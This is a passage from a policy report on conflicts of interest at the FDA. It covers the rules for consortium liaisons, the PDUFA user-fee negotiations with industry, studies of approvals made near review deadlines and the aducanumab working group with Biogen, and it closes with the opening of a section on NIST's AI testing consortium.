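These limits suit consortium work because a liaison may advise a dozen companies at once, and forbidding nearly all shares in them is simpler than checking for a conflict before every meeting. But the limits do not prevent a liaison from becoming attached to a project or hoping for a later job with a member company.

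### How the rules work in practice

The center must keep a public list of the partnerships it has approved. In November 2026 the FDA's list included the safety consortium and ACTTION, the partnership that IMMPACT had joined in 2011. The list did not name the liaisons or record recusals, rejected applications or withdrawals. The manual requires the coordinator to keep a database of liaisons and the outcome of every request, but not to record recusals. The center could therefore publish much of the omitted information without collecting anything new.

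The list may also be incomplete. The Office of Translational Sciences reported coordinating the center's work in 2025 with the Decentralized Trials and Research Alliance, the National Hepatitis B Consortium and a group studying muscle inflammation. None was on the list in November 2026. The center may have stopped working with them, or it may be slow to update the page.

Companies can also meet with the center as a group without a liaison. In 2025 the same office managed eight "critical path innovation meetings," nonbinding discussions of new approaches to drug development. At one, major drug developers and the FDA discussed treatments for children with inflammatory bowel disease. The liaison manual covers continuing groups, so its assurances about fees and publicity would not apply to a single meeting.

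The best evidence about the FDA's ethics checks dates from 2016 and concerns financial disclosure. That year, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) examined the agency's ethics program. About 70% of the FDA's 17,000 employees filed confidential reports, and the agency had only 14 specialists to review more than 12,000 reports. In a sample of 74 annual reports from the drug center, employees filed 95% on time, but ethics officials certified only 12% on time (OGE, *Ethics Program Review*, 2017). The FDA later cleared most of the backlog.

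Late reviews matter for liaisons because the same ethics division may have to decide whether a liaison should step aside. But the earlier review did not examine work with consortia, and its figures may be out of date. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) announced a newer review, *Audit of the Food and Drug Administration's Efforts To Oversee and Prevent* (2024), in December 2024 but had not published a report by July 2026.

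The inspector general had criticized the FDA before. FDAnews' *HHS Investigation* (2006) reported the finding that the agency was not doing enough to ensure employees' outside activities complied with conflict-of-interest rules. The FDA rejected that conclusion.

The liaison manual binds only the drug center's staff. Employees of other FDA centers who join the same consortium must ask their own managers which rules apply, although the manual suggests that similar principles may be appropriate. This could matter for a safety test, because the drug center and the center that regulates vaccines and other biological products jointly run the program for accepting biological markers. Scientists from both centers could attend the same meeting, and only those from the drug center would have to follow the manual.

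## Drug user fees and the budget talks between the FDA and industry

The FDA drug center's manual forbids consortium organizers from promoting industry money as a way to buy access to the agency. But drug companies already fund most of the center's work on new medicines through fees required by the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). Every five years, their trade associations negotiate with the FDA over what it will do in return.

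### What companies pay and what the FDA promises

A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a new drug, and a yearly program fee for the drug once it is approved. The U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees* sets out how much the FDA should collect in total, with 20% coming from application fees and 80% from program fees.

Figures in FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* imply that companies paid the equivalent of 68 full application fees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, for a total of about $293 million, or $4.3 million each. They also paid 2,781 program fees of about $404,000 each. An application that needs no clinical data on safety or effectiveness costs half the full amount. Many applicants pay nothing, mainly because their drug treats a rare disease or because they are small companies submitting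 their first application.

The FDA will not accept an application until the company has paid the fees it owes. The agency keeps the fee if it reviews the drug and rejects it, but the company can resubmit the same drug without paying again.

In return, the FDA promises to meet deadlines listed in a commitment letter, currently *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six. Priority reviews are for drugs that might be a significant improvement. Both periods start after an initial 60-day check, so a company should normally have its answer within a year of applying, or within eight months for a priority drug.

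The FDA promises only to make a decision by that date. It can meet the deadline by sending the company a complete response letter, in which it explains why it will not approve the application in its present form.

Reviews are faster than they were. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the country's largest business lobby, reports an average review time of more than 29 months in 1992, compared with medians today of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber credits the fees, which paid for more reviewers. But review deadlines began at the same time, so the improvement does not show whether the fees or the deadlines mattered more.

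At first, the FDA could spend the fees only on work done between receiving an application and deciding on it. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) explains, Congress later let the agency use them for earlier stages of drug development and for monitoring drugs already on sale.

The FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it, which puts staff jobs at risk. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a paper from the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, says that layoff notices were prepared for thousands of reviewers as past deadlines approached.

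### How much of the budget comes from fees

Fees covered 7% of the cost of the review program in fiscal year 1993 and now cover more than three quarters of it. The share is lower for the FDA as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) and the FDA's financial report.

| What the money pays for | Fees | Total | Fee share |
|---|---|---|---|
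| The whole FDA, fiscal year 2026 | $3.64 billion | $7.07 billion | 52% |
| The human drugs program, including generic drugs, fiscal year 2026 | $1.81 billion | $2.50 billion | 73% |
| Drug review under PDUFA, fiscal year 2025 | $1.36 billion | $1.76 billion | 77% |

The first row includes fees from other industries. Tobacco companies alone pay for a program costing $688 million.

Congress wanted the fees to add to its own funding, not replace it, so the law sets three conditions that the FDA must meet each year to collect and spend them:

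- Congress must give the FDA at least as much for salaries and expenses, apart from fees, as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation.
- Congress must specify the amount of fees in that year's spending law.
- The FDA must spend at least as much of its ordinary appropriations on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation and with a small margin for shortfalls.

These conditions are easier to meet than they sound because the baseline is so old. In 2025, the first condition required $1.59 billion in ordinary funding for the FDA. Congress provided $3.52 billion, so it could have cut that funding by more than half and still met the condition. The third required the FDA to spend $288 million, and it spent $399 million. The conditions prevent a collapse in public funding but do not keep the fee share from rising. Between 2023 and 2026, ordinary funding for the human drugs program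 fell from $761 million to $685 million while fees rose from $1.52 billion to $1.81 billion.

The spending rule can also hurt the FDA's other work. In August 2025, agency sources told the trade publication Pink Sheet that a House spending bill might force cuts to programs without user fees so that spending on drug review could reach its required minimum (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*).

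### Who sits in the room

The FDA negotiates each new commitment letter mainly with two trade associations, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which bring employees of their member companies to the talks. According to FDA minutes, eight agency officials met seven industry representatives at one finance session, including staff from Vertex, Eli Lilly, Bayer and Alkermes. Johnson & Johnson and Amgen employees attended a drug safety session in January 2026, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026).

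Patient and consumer groups do not attend these sessions. The U.S. Code's *Reauthorization; reporting requirements* gives them and the wider public a separate role:

- Before the talks, the FDA must hold a public meeting and take written comments for 30 days.
- During the talks, it must meet patient and consumer groups at least once a month.
- Within 30 days of every session with industry, it must publish minutes that describe any substantive proposals, the main disagreements and how the two sides resolved them.
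- After the talks, it must publish its recommendations, hold another public meeting, take comments for another 30 days and make any necessary revisions.

The minutes are a partial substitute for the open meetings that FACA would require. Congress strengthened the rule on them in December 2022. Before then, the FDA could wait to publish the minutes until just before it presented its recommendations to Congress.

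FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry between November 4, 2025 and January 8, 2026, but only three with patient and consumer groups by January 9. The count exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the industry talks were split among six groups that sometimes met on the same day. Still, the industry sessions were for bargaining over proposals, while the others were mostly for explaining programs and hearing opinions.

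The published minutes only partly help outsiders follow the bargaining. At one stakeholder meeting, according to FDA minutes, participants asked for more information about program changes mentioned in the industry minutes. At another, on April 20, participants criticized the exclusion of independent researchers from meetings between the FDA and industry about the safety of drugs already on the market, and complained that the agreement stressed speed and had no measures of public health (FDA, 2026). FDA staff replied that the changes refined existing practices and would not lower safety standards.

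Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants outside organizations to have "full and equal participation" in the negotiations. This would address the secrecy and the imbalance, but it might not make the FDA more cautious. Many patient groups want new drugs sooner, and at the April meeting some welcomed the plans for rare diseases. Some also depend on industry money. *Drug Money*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, found that drug companies often fund the groups that speak for patients at FDA meetings. During the 2015–16 talks, the FDA held six closed discussions with stakeholders and published only vague summaries.

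### The renewal due by September 2027

The current program expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA and industry had finished negotiating its successor, PDUFA VIII, by May 20, 2026. That day, according to the FDA's minutes (2026), patient and consumer groups asked whether the agency would publish its proposed changes to the law as well as the commitment letter. FDA staff said they would consider it, since this would depart from past practice.

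The FDA released the proposed letter in August and held a public meeting on September 16. The agenda, FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026), lists the director of the Office of New Drugs and a senior BIO official as presenters in the same session on the changes to drug review. It is normal for parties that have reached an agreement to appear together, but doing so makes the FDA and industry look like partners.

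The public could comment until October 16. The FDA must now send its final recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027.

The proposal would cut the program's base revenue by about $48 million, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). A contractor would assess how efficiently the FDA runs the program, and the agency could then reduce its fee revenue further from 2030. The proposal would also halve the application fee for a company that includes data from an early-stage US trial begun after October 1, 2027. Only US companies would qualify for the small business waiver. These fee changes need legislation.

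Another law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), describes an outside study of how the FDA conducts its first review of each application, intended partly to reduce avoidable complete response letters. This is sensible when the problem is a factory defect that the company could have fixed months earlier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA sends too many of these letters about drugs it eventually approves. But a regulator judged partly by how seldom it refuses applications could become reluctant to refuse them. Participants in the April meeting asked whether the agreement set a percentage target.

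### Money for biomarkers and consortia

The fees provide no dedicated funding for the FDA's qualification of biological markers. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* reports that 11 markers had qualified by January 2026, eight of them under a process that predated a 2016 reform, and 63 more were in development. One tool took five years to get through qualification, and an Amgen executive who had worked on it blamed the long gaps between stages on the lack of user fees and dedicated staff.

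In January 2026 the FDA and industry agreed on draft language about such tools. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the final proposal includes a promise to apply the lessons of biomarker qualification in routine reviews, but neither law firm mentions dedicated money for qualification. The proposal also includes up to ten public workshops on rare diseases with industry, universities and patient advocates. FDA staff who work on cell and gene therapies would continue to join outside collaborations. These commitments support joint research without funding a particular consortium.

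Dedicated fees would probably shorten the wait for a decision on a test such as the liver marker. They would also make biomarker qualification part of the fee negotiations between the FDA and industry, as drug review already is. The five companies in the liver consortium could help pay for the review of their own test, and their trade associations could negotiate the review deadline.

The present arrangement has its own risk, since an understaffed agency has to rely on other people's work. Janet Woodcock, the former head of the FDA's drug center, said after the agency's recent staff losses that patient groups, professional societies and industry would have to lead biomarker development for the next few years. If they do, FDA advisers will have less influence over the research, and reviewers may have fewer colleagues who know a test well enough to question it.

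### The argument that fees capture the FDA

The five-year renewal of user fees raises a more serious concern than the usual fear that a regulator will approve a bad drug because the company has paid. The FDA needs Congress to pass a new law for each renewal, and according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has generally accepted, without changes, the terms that the agency and industry negotiated. Industry therefore helps write the goals by which Congress judges the agency, and Congress has been a weaker check than the renewal rule suggests.

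Industry can benefit from the talks without threatening anyone. Officials know that a failed renewal could lead to thousands of job losses, and they spend months discussing the companies' complaints about delays while nobody in the room speaks for the patients whom a dangerous drug might harm. After enough rounds, officials may come to share the companies' outlook and see a late decision as a failure but a poor decision as bad luck, which would be a form of capture even without favors.

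Fees also make an FDA scientist's participation in a consortium look worse. Amgen, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson all backed the kidney project whose plan the FDA accepted in 2024, and employees of all three took part in the latest fee talks. A company can thus help pay for the drug center, negotiate its deadlines and work with the center's scientists on a test that the center will later judge. Each role is lawful, and the rules for each are fairly sensible. But neither the manual for liaisons, which covers only the consortium, nor the fee law, which covers only the budget, addresses the combination.

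Suppose the liaison to the liver test consortium doubts that the marker works. The law forbids the five companies to add to the liaison's salary, but they help negotiate the fee program that the liaison's center depends on. Fees can cover scientific and policy work related to drug review, so they may also pay for some of the liaison's own hours. If the liaison stays quiet, an outsider can't tell whether the liaison deferred to the companies or changed their mind on scientific grounds. Critics had a similar suspicion about the FDA's close work with Biogen on an Alzheimer's drug.

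### The reply: the fees do not depend on the decision

The FDA's defenders can point out that a company owes the application fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so a reviewer can reject the drug without losing the money that pays for the review. In its financial report, the FDA describes user fees as "not a fee for service," because it pools them and spends them on the whole program.

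This answer is strong for application fees, but less obviously so for program fees, which bring in four times as much and are owed only on approved drugs. However, the FDA sets each year's fees to reach a revenue target that the law determines in advance. If it approved one more drug, it would divide roughly the same target among 2,782 products instead of 2,781, and each program fee would fall by about $145. The agency would gain almost nothing, apart from small differences between the target and what it collects.

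The FDA's budget gives it little reason to approve any particular drug, but it does give the agency a reason to keep companies willing to support the next renewal of the user fees. The weak link between the budget and individual approvals is a good reply to the fear that companies buy approvals, but it doesn't address industry's influence over deadlines and priorities.

Defenders also argue that slow reviews harm people. Patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval are harder to notice than patients killed by a bad drug, so a regulator without deadlines may be too cautious. If Congress funded the FDA entirely, the agency would depend on annual budget fights instead of five-year negotiations, and politicians could use its funding to punish decisions they disliked. The FDA is also not unusually dependent on fees. In *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, Maryanne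 Demasi (2022) reported that industry fees supplied 89% of the European Medicines Agency's budget and 96% of the budget of Australia's drug regulator.

### Do faster reviews save lives?

Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2008) tried to compare the benefits and harms of PDUFA in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*. They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the law and used sales data to value the earlier access. By their estimate, consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion and drug makers gained $7 billion to $11 billion.

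The economists estimated that the combined gain was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted in the program's first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even if PDUFA caused all of that harm, they calculated, the loss was at most about 56,000 years of life.

To estimate the years of life gained, the economists divided a sum of money by the value of a year of life, about $100,000, rather than counting patients who lived longer. The sum included the companies' gains. Counting only consumers' gains would give about 70,000 to 200,000 years, which is still more than the estimated harm, but by a much smaller margin. The estimate of harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with serious side effects, so "at most" applies only to withdrawals.

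The study is reasonable evidence that faster access was quite valuable. But it evaluates PDUFA as a whole, so it cannot show whether drug companies had to pay for it. Congress could have paid for the same reviewers with tax money and set the same deadlines, and the health benefits should have been about the same.

### Approvals just before a deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that PDUFA had concentrated the FDA's approvals in the weeks just before review deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

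The odds that a company would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that a manufacturer would stop selling at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high. The first estimate was very uncertain because safety withdrawals are rare (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

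FDA staff replied in the same journal, the New England Journal of Medicine, a few months later. They said the researchers' data contained errors and the link was no longer statistically significant once the agency had corrected them. Carpenter and his colleagues acknowledged errors and reran the analysis, but maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems. The original figures are therefore unreliable estimates of the size of any effect, and the exchange did not settle whether there was one.

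Carpenter returned to the question with other colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems, this time counting safety alerts as well as withdrawals and severe warnings. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short the discussion near the end of a review.

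Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve easy drugs early and need all the available time for difficult ones. The difficult drugs would then be more likely to cause trouble later, even if nobody had rushed.

A larger gap in the argument against fees is that the researchers compared only drugs that went through the same fee-funded system, so they could study the effect of being near a deadline but not the effect of industry money. If they were right, the remedy might be a more flexible deadline, which the FDA could adopt without giving up any fee revenue.

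### Newer evidence on deadlines

Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, they counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety communications. About a third of the products had at least one such event. Those approved close to a deadline had events at 1.9 times the rate of the others.

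In the same study, products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of those that took longer. This suggests that speed alone is not the problem. The most likely explanation is that the FDA reviews a drug quickly when the evidence is clear. Deadlines may do the most harm when reviewers still have doubts and little time left, but the study could not fully separate the effect of rushing from the effect of how hard the drug was to evaluate.

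The best evidence for separating the effects of deadlines from those of fees comes from dates unrelated to PDUFA. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators in several countries approved more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. The drugs approved in those periods were later associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The economists thought officials were trying to finish pending work before a natural break.

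The findings suggest that a target date, such as the start of a holiday, can lower the quality of a review even when nobody has negotiated it with industry. The fee system may still contribute to the problem, because PDUFA created more deadlines and made them matter to the agency's budget. Many of the foreign regulators also charge fees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of industry funding.

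### Looking for the effect of the money itself

In 2002, the Government Accountability Office compared how many drugs approved before and after the end of 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Companies had withdrawn 3.10% of the drugs approved from 1985 through 1992 and 3.47% of those approved from 1993 through 2000. The difference is small and hard to attribute to any one cause, because the fees, deadlines and new reviewers were introduced together and the newer drugs had been on sale for less time. The result makes a disastrous effect on safety unlikely but cannot rule out a moderate one.

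In *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) reviewed the changes that Congress had made to the FDA's rules when it renewed the user fee program. They concluded that these changes had favored the drug industry by lowering regulatory standards, shortening reviews and giving companies more of a role in the FDA's decisions.

This is closer to the serious version of the capture argument because it concerns the rules that companies can influence through a renewal. But Congress might have made some of the same changes anyway. Patient groups and many politicians also wanted faster approvals, and Congress often attaches unrelated FDA measures to a renewal because the renewal has to pass. A stronger study would compare these laws with FDA legislation that Congress passed without a fee deadline.

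None of these researchers studied the tests that consortia submit. One could compare tests backed by fee-paying companies with tests from universities on how long the FDA took and how much it narrowed the proposed use. The FDA has qualified too few markers for this comparison to reveal much, unless it also released details of the proposals it turned down.

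## Aducanumab: the joint working group of the FDA and Biogen

From July 2019 to July 2020, FDA scientists helped the drug company Biogen analyze two trials of its Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab. Some of those scientists then reviewed Biogen's application to sell it. The FDA drug center's manual bars its liaisons to consortia from discussing a particular company's drug, but the manual did not apply here because Biogen came to the FDA as an ordinary applicant. The case shows some of what can go wrong when the same people advise a company and judge its product.

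### Two trials with different results

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two identically designed trials, numbered 301 and 302, to test whether the drug also slowed mental decline. Biogen stopped both on March 21, 2019, after an interim analysis of about half the patients predicted failure.

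That analysis had assumed that the drug would do about equally well in both trials, but fuller data suggested otherwise. In trial 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than those on a placebo. In trial 301, the high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group.

In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviewers, discussed the results with Biogen's head of research at a conference and suggested a formal meeting, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. At that meeting, on June 14, the FDA listed five possible conclusions, ranging from full approval to a finding that the drug did not work. The FDA and Biogen agreed to analyze the data together in a "working group."

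The committees also published FDA records of the collaboration under the title *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). At the first working group meeting, on July 2, participants agreed that leaders from each side would speak twice a week and brief Dunn and a Biogen vice president weekly. The minutes include a reminder to maintain "scientific rigor and equipoise," but also a remark that the team "should feel proud to be driving this endeavor forward." Biogen kept the records of the group's meetings.

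The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the year. Their breakdown lists 52 working group meetings and 66 other calls and email exchanges, a total of 118, so the count is approximate. The count also gives an email exchange the same weight as a meeting. The true number may be higher, because the FDA had no clear record of its informal contacts with the company.

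### How the statisticians dropped out

The working group first considered whether stopping the trials early had made the data unusable. FDA statisticians took part in this stage. The group then tried to explain why trial 301 had failed. In one analysis, it compared patients in that trial who had received more than eight uninterrupted high doses with similar patients on a placebo. The high-dose patients seemed to benefit about as much as their counterparts in trial 302, which suggested that trial 301 had failed because too few people received enough of the drug.

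This analysis is a reasonable way to look for an explanation, but it provides only weak evidence. Patients who can stay on a high dose may differ from those who cannot, so the comparison is no longer randomized. Anyone who searches a failed trial after seeing the results also has a good chance of finding some group that did well.

Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, was one of the working group's first leaders. In September 2019, Massie told colleagues that the evidence did not meet the legal standard for approval. Around October, by Massie's account, the neurology staff said the statisticians were no longer needed, and the group stopped inviting them. The statisticians continued to attend the formal meetings with Biogen.

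That same October, nine months before Biogen completed its application, the FDA told the company that the evidence pointed toward full approval.

### The joint briefing document and the votes

Biogen completed the application on July 7, 2020, and the FDA scheduled a meeting of its outside advisory committee on neurology drugs for November 6. The company and the agency normally write separate briefing documents for such a meeting. Michael Carome of Public Citizen told Drug Discovery & Development that the FDA's document often conflicts with the company's to some degree, which helps the committee see the weaknesses.

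The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint document on aducanumab. The agency had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments and could adjust its own sections. On October 9, FDA staff asked the company to move a paragraph the agency had written for its own section into Biogen's, so the committee read that paragraph as Biogen's.

The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due. Their dissenting review became an appendix that began on page 246.

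The committee was not persuaded. The HHS inspector general's report *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) gives the votes of the committee's 11 members.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trial 302 on its own provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
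| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all the evidence, can trial 302 serve as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

### Approval on other grounds

A council of senior FDA drug officials discussed the data on March 31 and April 7, 2021. Most members thought the evidence did not meet the standard for ordinary approval and recommended a third trial. But one senior leader suggested accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial.

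The FDA used the removal of amyloid plaques as the surrogate endpoint for aducanumab. Dunn had told the advisory committee in November that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, and the agency never asked the committee whether it should. On April 26, several of the FDA's most senior officials supported accelerated approval, while the director of its biostatistics office dissented. The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021, and three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest.

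The approval covered Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had enrolled only patients in its early stages. The House committees found that the FDA had suggested this broad wording to Biogen. Some Biogen staff feared the company would lose credibility by promoting the drug for patients it had not studied, but Biogen planned not to "push back" and apparently never told the agency about these concerns. The company asked for narrower wording a month after the approval, following public criticism.

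Here Biogen was deferring to the FDA, which does not fit the usual pattern of regulatory capture. This suggests that close collaboration has another risk. A company eager to keep the FDA's support may stop raising doubts that the agency needs to hear.

Aducanumab sold poorly. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so it will probably never be clear whether the drug slows decline. The FDA has since given full approval to two other drugs that clear plaques, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. These approvals lend some support to the agency's reliance on amyloid, but they do not show that aducanumab worked or that the FDA had reviewed it properly.

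### The FDA's defense

Public Citizen complained about the collaboration in December 2020 and January 2021. The drug center's Office of Medical Policy then reviewed it internally, finishing on May 30, eight days before the approval. The office found that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was consistent with the FDA's public health mission. It found no evidence that the contacts before the application were inappropriate.

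The reviewers mainly argued that FDA policy encourages staff to advise companies, especially about diseases with few treatments. Two identical trials had produced opposite results, and the difference needed explaining. Dunn thought trial 302 might be "a home run." Dunn's office also believed it was following instructions from Janet Woodcock, who headed the drug center, to be proactive with companies.

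After the House report, the FDA told Becker's Hospital Review that it often interacts with companies during the approval process (*Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*). The inspector general's report confirms that the agency generally gives more intensive guidance on drugs seeking accelerated approval.

This is a good defense of frequent meetings, but a less convincing one of the decision to analyze the data jointly, because the FDA agreed to do so before anyone had done the work needed to tell whether trial 302 was a clear success. It does not apply to the joint briefing document. Even the internal review concluded that the document was "not an appropriate approach" when the FDA's own experts disagreed, and that the disagreement had reached senior managers too late.

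The internal review also had weaknesses as a test of the FDA's independence from Biogen. The director of the Office of Medical Policy had supported accelerated approval a month before the office finished the review, and so had the head of the drug center, who had requested the review. To show that close contact with companies is a core FDA activity, the reviewers cited the performance commitments in the user fee program, which the agency had negotiated with industry.

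### What changed afterward

In July 2021 Peter Stein, director of the Office of New Drugs, proposed a plan to address the internal review's recommendations. The plan included guidelines on joint briefing documents, a workshop on handling scientific disagreements, better briefings for senior leaders and training on how to document contacts with companies. In August 2022 the FDA told the House committees that it was still making the changes.

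The inspector general's 2025 report found that the FDA's official file on aducanumab documented only 13 meetings with Biogen, five of them during the year of the working group. Two other drugs in the report's sample of 24 had more meetings on file, so a reader of the aducanumab file would have had little reason to think the collaboration unusual. Records were incomplete for other drugs too, and about a quarter of the 152 meetings in the sample had no minutes or summary of their own.

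The FDA agreed with the inspector general that it should document meetings properly and said it had already updated its procedures. The HHS OIG page for *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* lists that recommendation as implemented on May 18, 2026.

The FDA rejected the inspector general's other recommendation. In 2022, Congress required the agency to set up a council of senior leaders to keep its use of accelerated approval consistent. The inspector general wanted the FDA to define when that council must advise on a drug, for example when reviewers disagree or an advisory committee raises serious concerns. The FDA replied that this would waste senior officials' time and could disqualify them from deciding a later appeal. It offered to have the relevant center's leaders give the advice instead. That would have changed little for aducanumab, because the drug center's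 leaders were already involved. The inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented.

The FDA has partly dealt with joint briefing documents through a draft guideline on their use for cancer drugs (FDA, 2024), which was still not final in July 2026. Citeline's *Point/Counterpoint* reports that under the guideline, the company and the agency contribute separately, without discussing the text. Companies in other fields may still ask their reviewers for a joint document, according to an FDA notice.

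The drug center has also revised its manual on internal disagreements, FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025). Decision-makers must now explain why they disagree with another office and give that office enough notice to escalate the matter. But the wording on when to escalate appears weaker. According to the internal review, an unresolved disagreement between offices "should be escalated" under the earlier version. Under the current text, it "may be elevated" if staff judge it important enough.

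### What the case supports

None of these inquiries reported a payment from Biogen to an FDA official. This is only modest evidence that there was no payment, since none of the inquiries was mainly looking for one. Pink Sheet's *Beyond Aduhelm* pointed out that the inspector general was conducting a "review" rather than an "investigation," which could have had more serious legal consequences. Still, the events make sense without any payment, because Dunn and Biogen both hoped for the first drug to change the course of Alzheimer's disease.

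It is harder to say whether working together made the FDA's staff less objective. Dunn was enthusiastic about trial 302 before the working group existed, so his enthusiasm may have led to the collaboration rather than resulted from it. Massie helped lead the group and remained unconvinced. But once the statisticians had left, the FDA staff who met Biogen regularly were mostly people who already thought the drug might work. Those meetings could easily have reinforced a shared view, because nobody there had the job of questioning it.

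The case concerns one company and one product, and it was unusual. The inspector general had similar concerns about only two of the other 23 drugs it reviewed, and BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) noted that the report found no malfeasance or systemic problems. Officials can evidently become committed to a drug without a joint working group, as happened with one of those two drugs, eteplirsen, which treats a fatal muscle disease. An FDA office director formally objected that the head of the drug center had made clear an intention to approve it whatever the reviewers concluded, though the commissioner found the center head's involvement appropriate.

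### Which consortium rules would have caught it

If the liaison manual had applied to aducanumab, several of its rules would have stopped or limited the collaboration:

- The ban on discussing a particular company's drug would have ended the working group at its first meeting.
- The ban on predicting a review's conclusion would have covered the FDA's message in October 2019 that the evidence pointed toward full approval.
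- The ban on commenting on a planned submission would have kept FDA staff from helping Biogen with its sections of the briefing document.
- The recusal rule would have let the center remove Dunn and the clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, from the review, because both had a significant role in the analysis behind the application.

It is less certain that the requirement for the center director's approval would have helped. Senior leaders would have known a year earlier, but they might well have approved, since Dunn's office thought it was doing what the center wanted.

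Other failures were outside the manual's scope. It governs how staff deal with outside groups, so it would not have kept the statisticians in the discussion. It also would not have prevented the switch to accelerated approval. Several of the senior officials who supported the switch had not belonged to the working group, so the FDA might have approved the drug even if Dunn and Krudys had stepped aside. The manual would also have done little to improve the records, because it leaves the consortium's organizer to publish what the group does, much as the FDA left Biogen to keep the minutes.

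The rules on shareholdings, outside salaries and gifts would not have exposed a problem, because there was no sign of a financial conflict. The Federal Advisory Committee Act worked as intended, in that independent experts met in public and voted on the evidence, but their votes did not bind the FDA.

The manual's largest gap is that it covers consortia but not a company's own application. Suppose one of the five companies in the liver test consortium is also developing a liver drug. The consortium's liaison could not help the company analyze its trial, but the company could still ask the FDA's reviewers for that help as an applicant, and they could give it without violating the manual.

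## The US AI testing center and the NIST AI Consortium

The FDA advises consortia that other organizations run, whereas the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) founded the NIST AI Consortium for joint research on AI testing, selects its members and takes part in the research. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST, tests models from some of the same companies under separate agreements. NIST cannot use the FDA's main argument for staying outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), because there is no nonprofit between NIST and the consortium's members.

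### The consortium and its contract

NIST announced its AI Consortium in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute Consortium. The founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited organizations that could contribute expertise, products, data or models to help measure how safe and trustworthy AI systems are. More than 280 organizations joined. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, nonprofits, and state and local governments among them.

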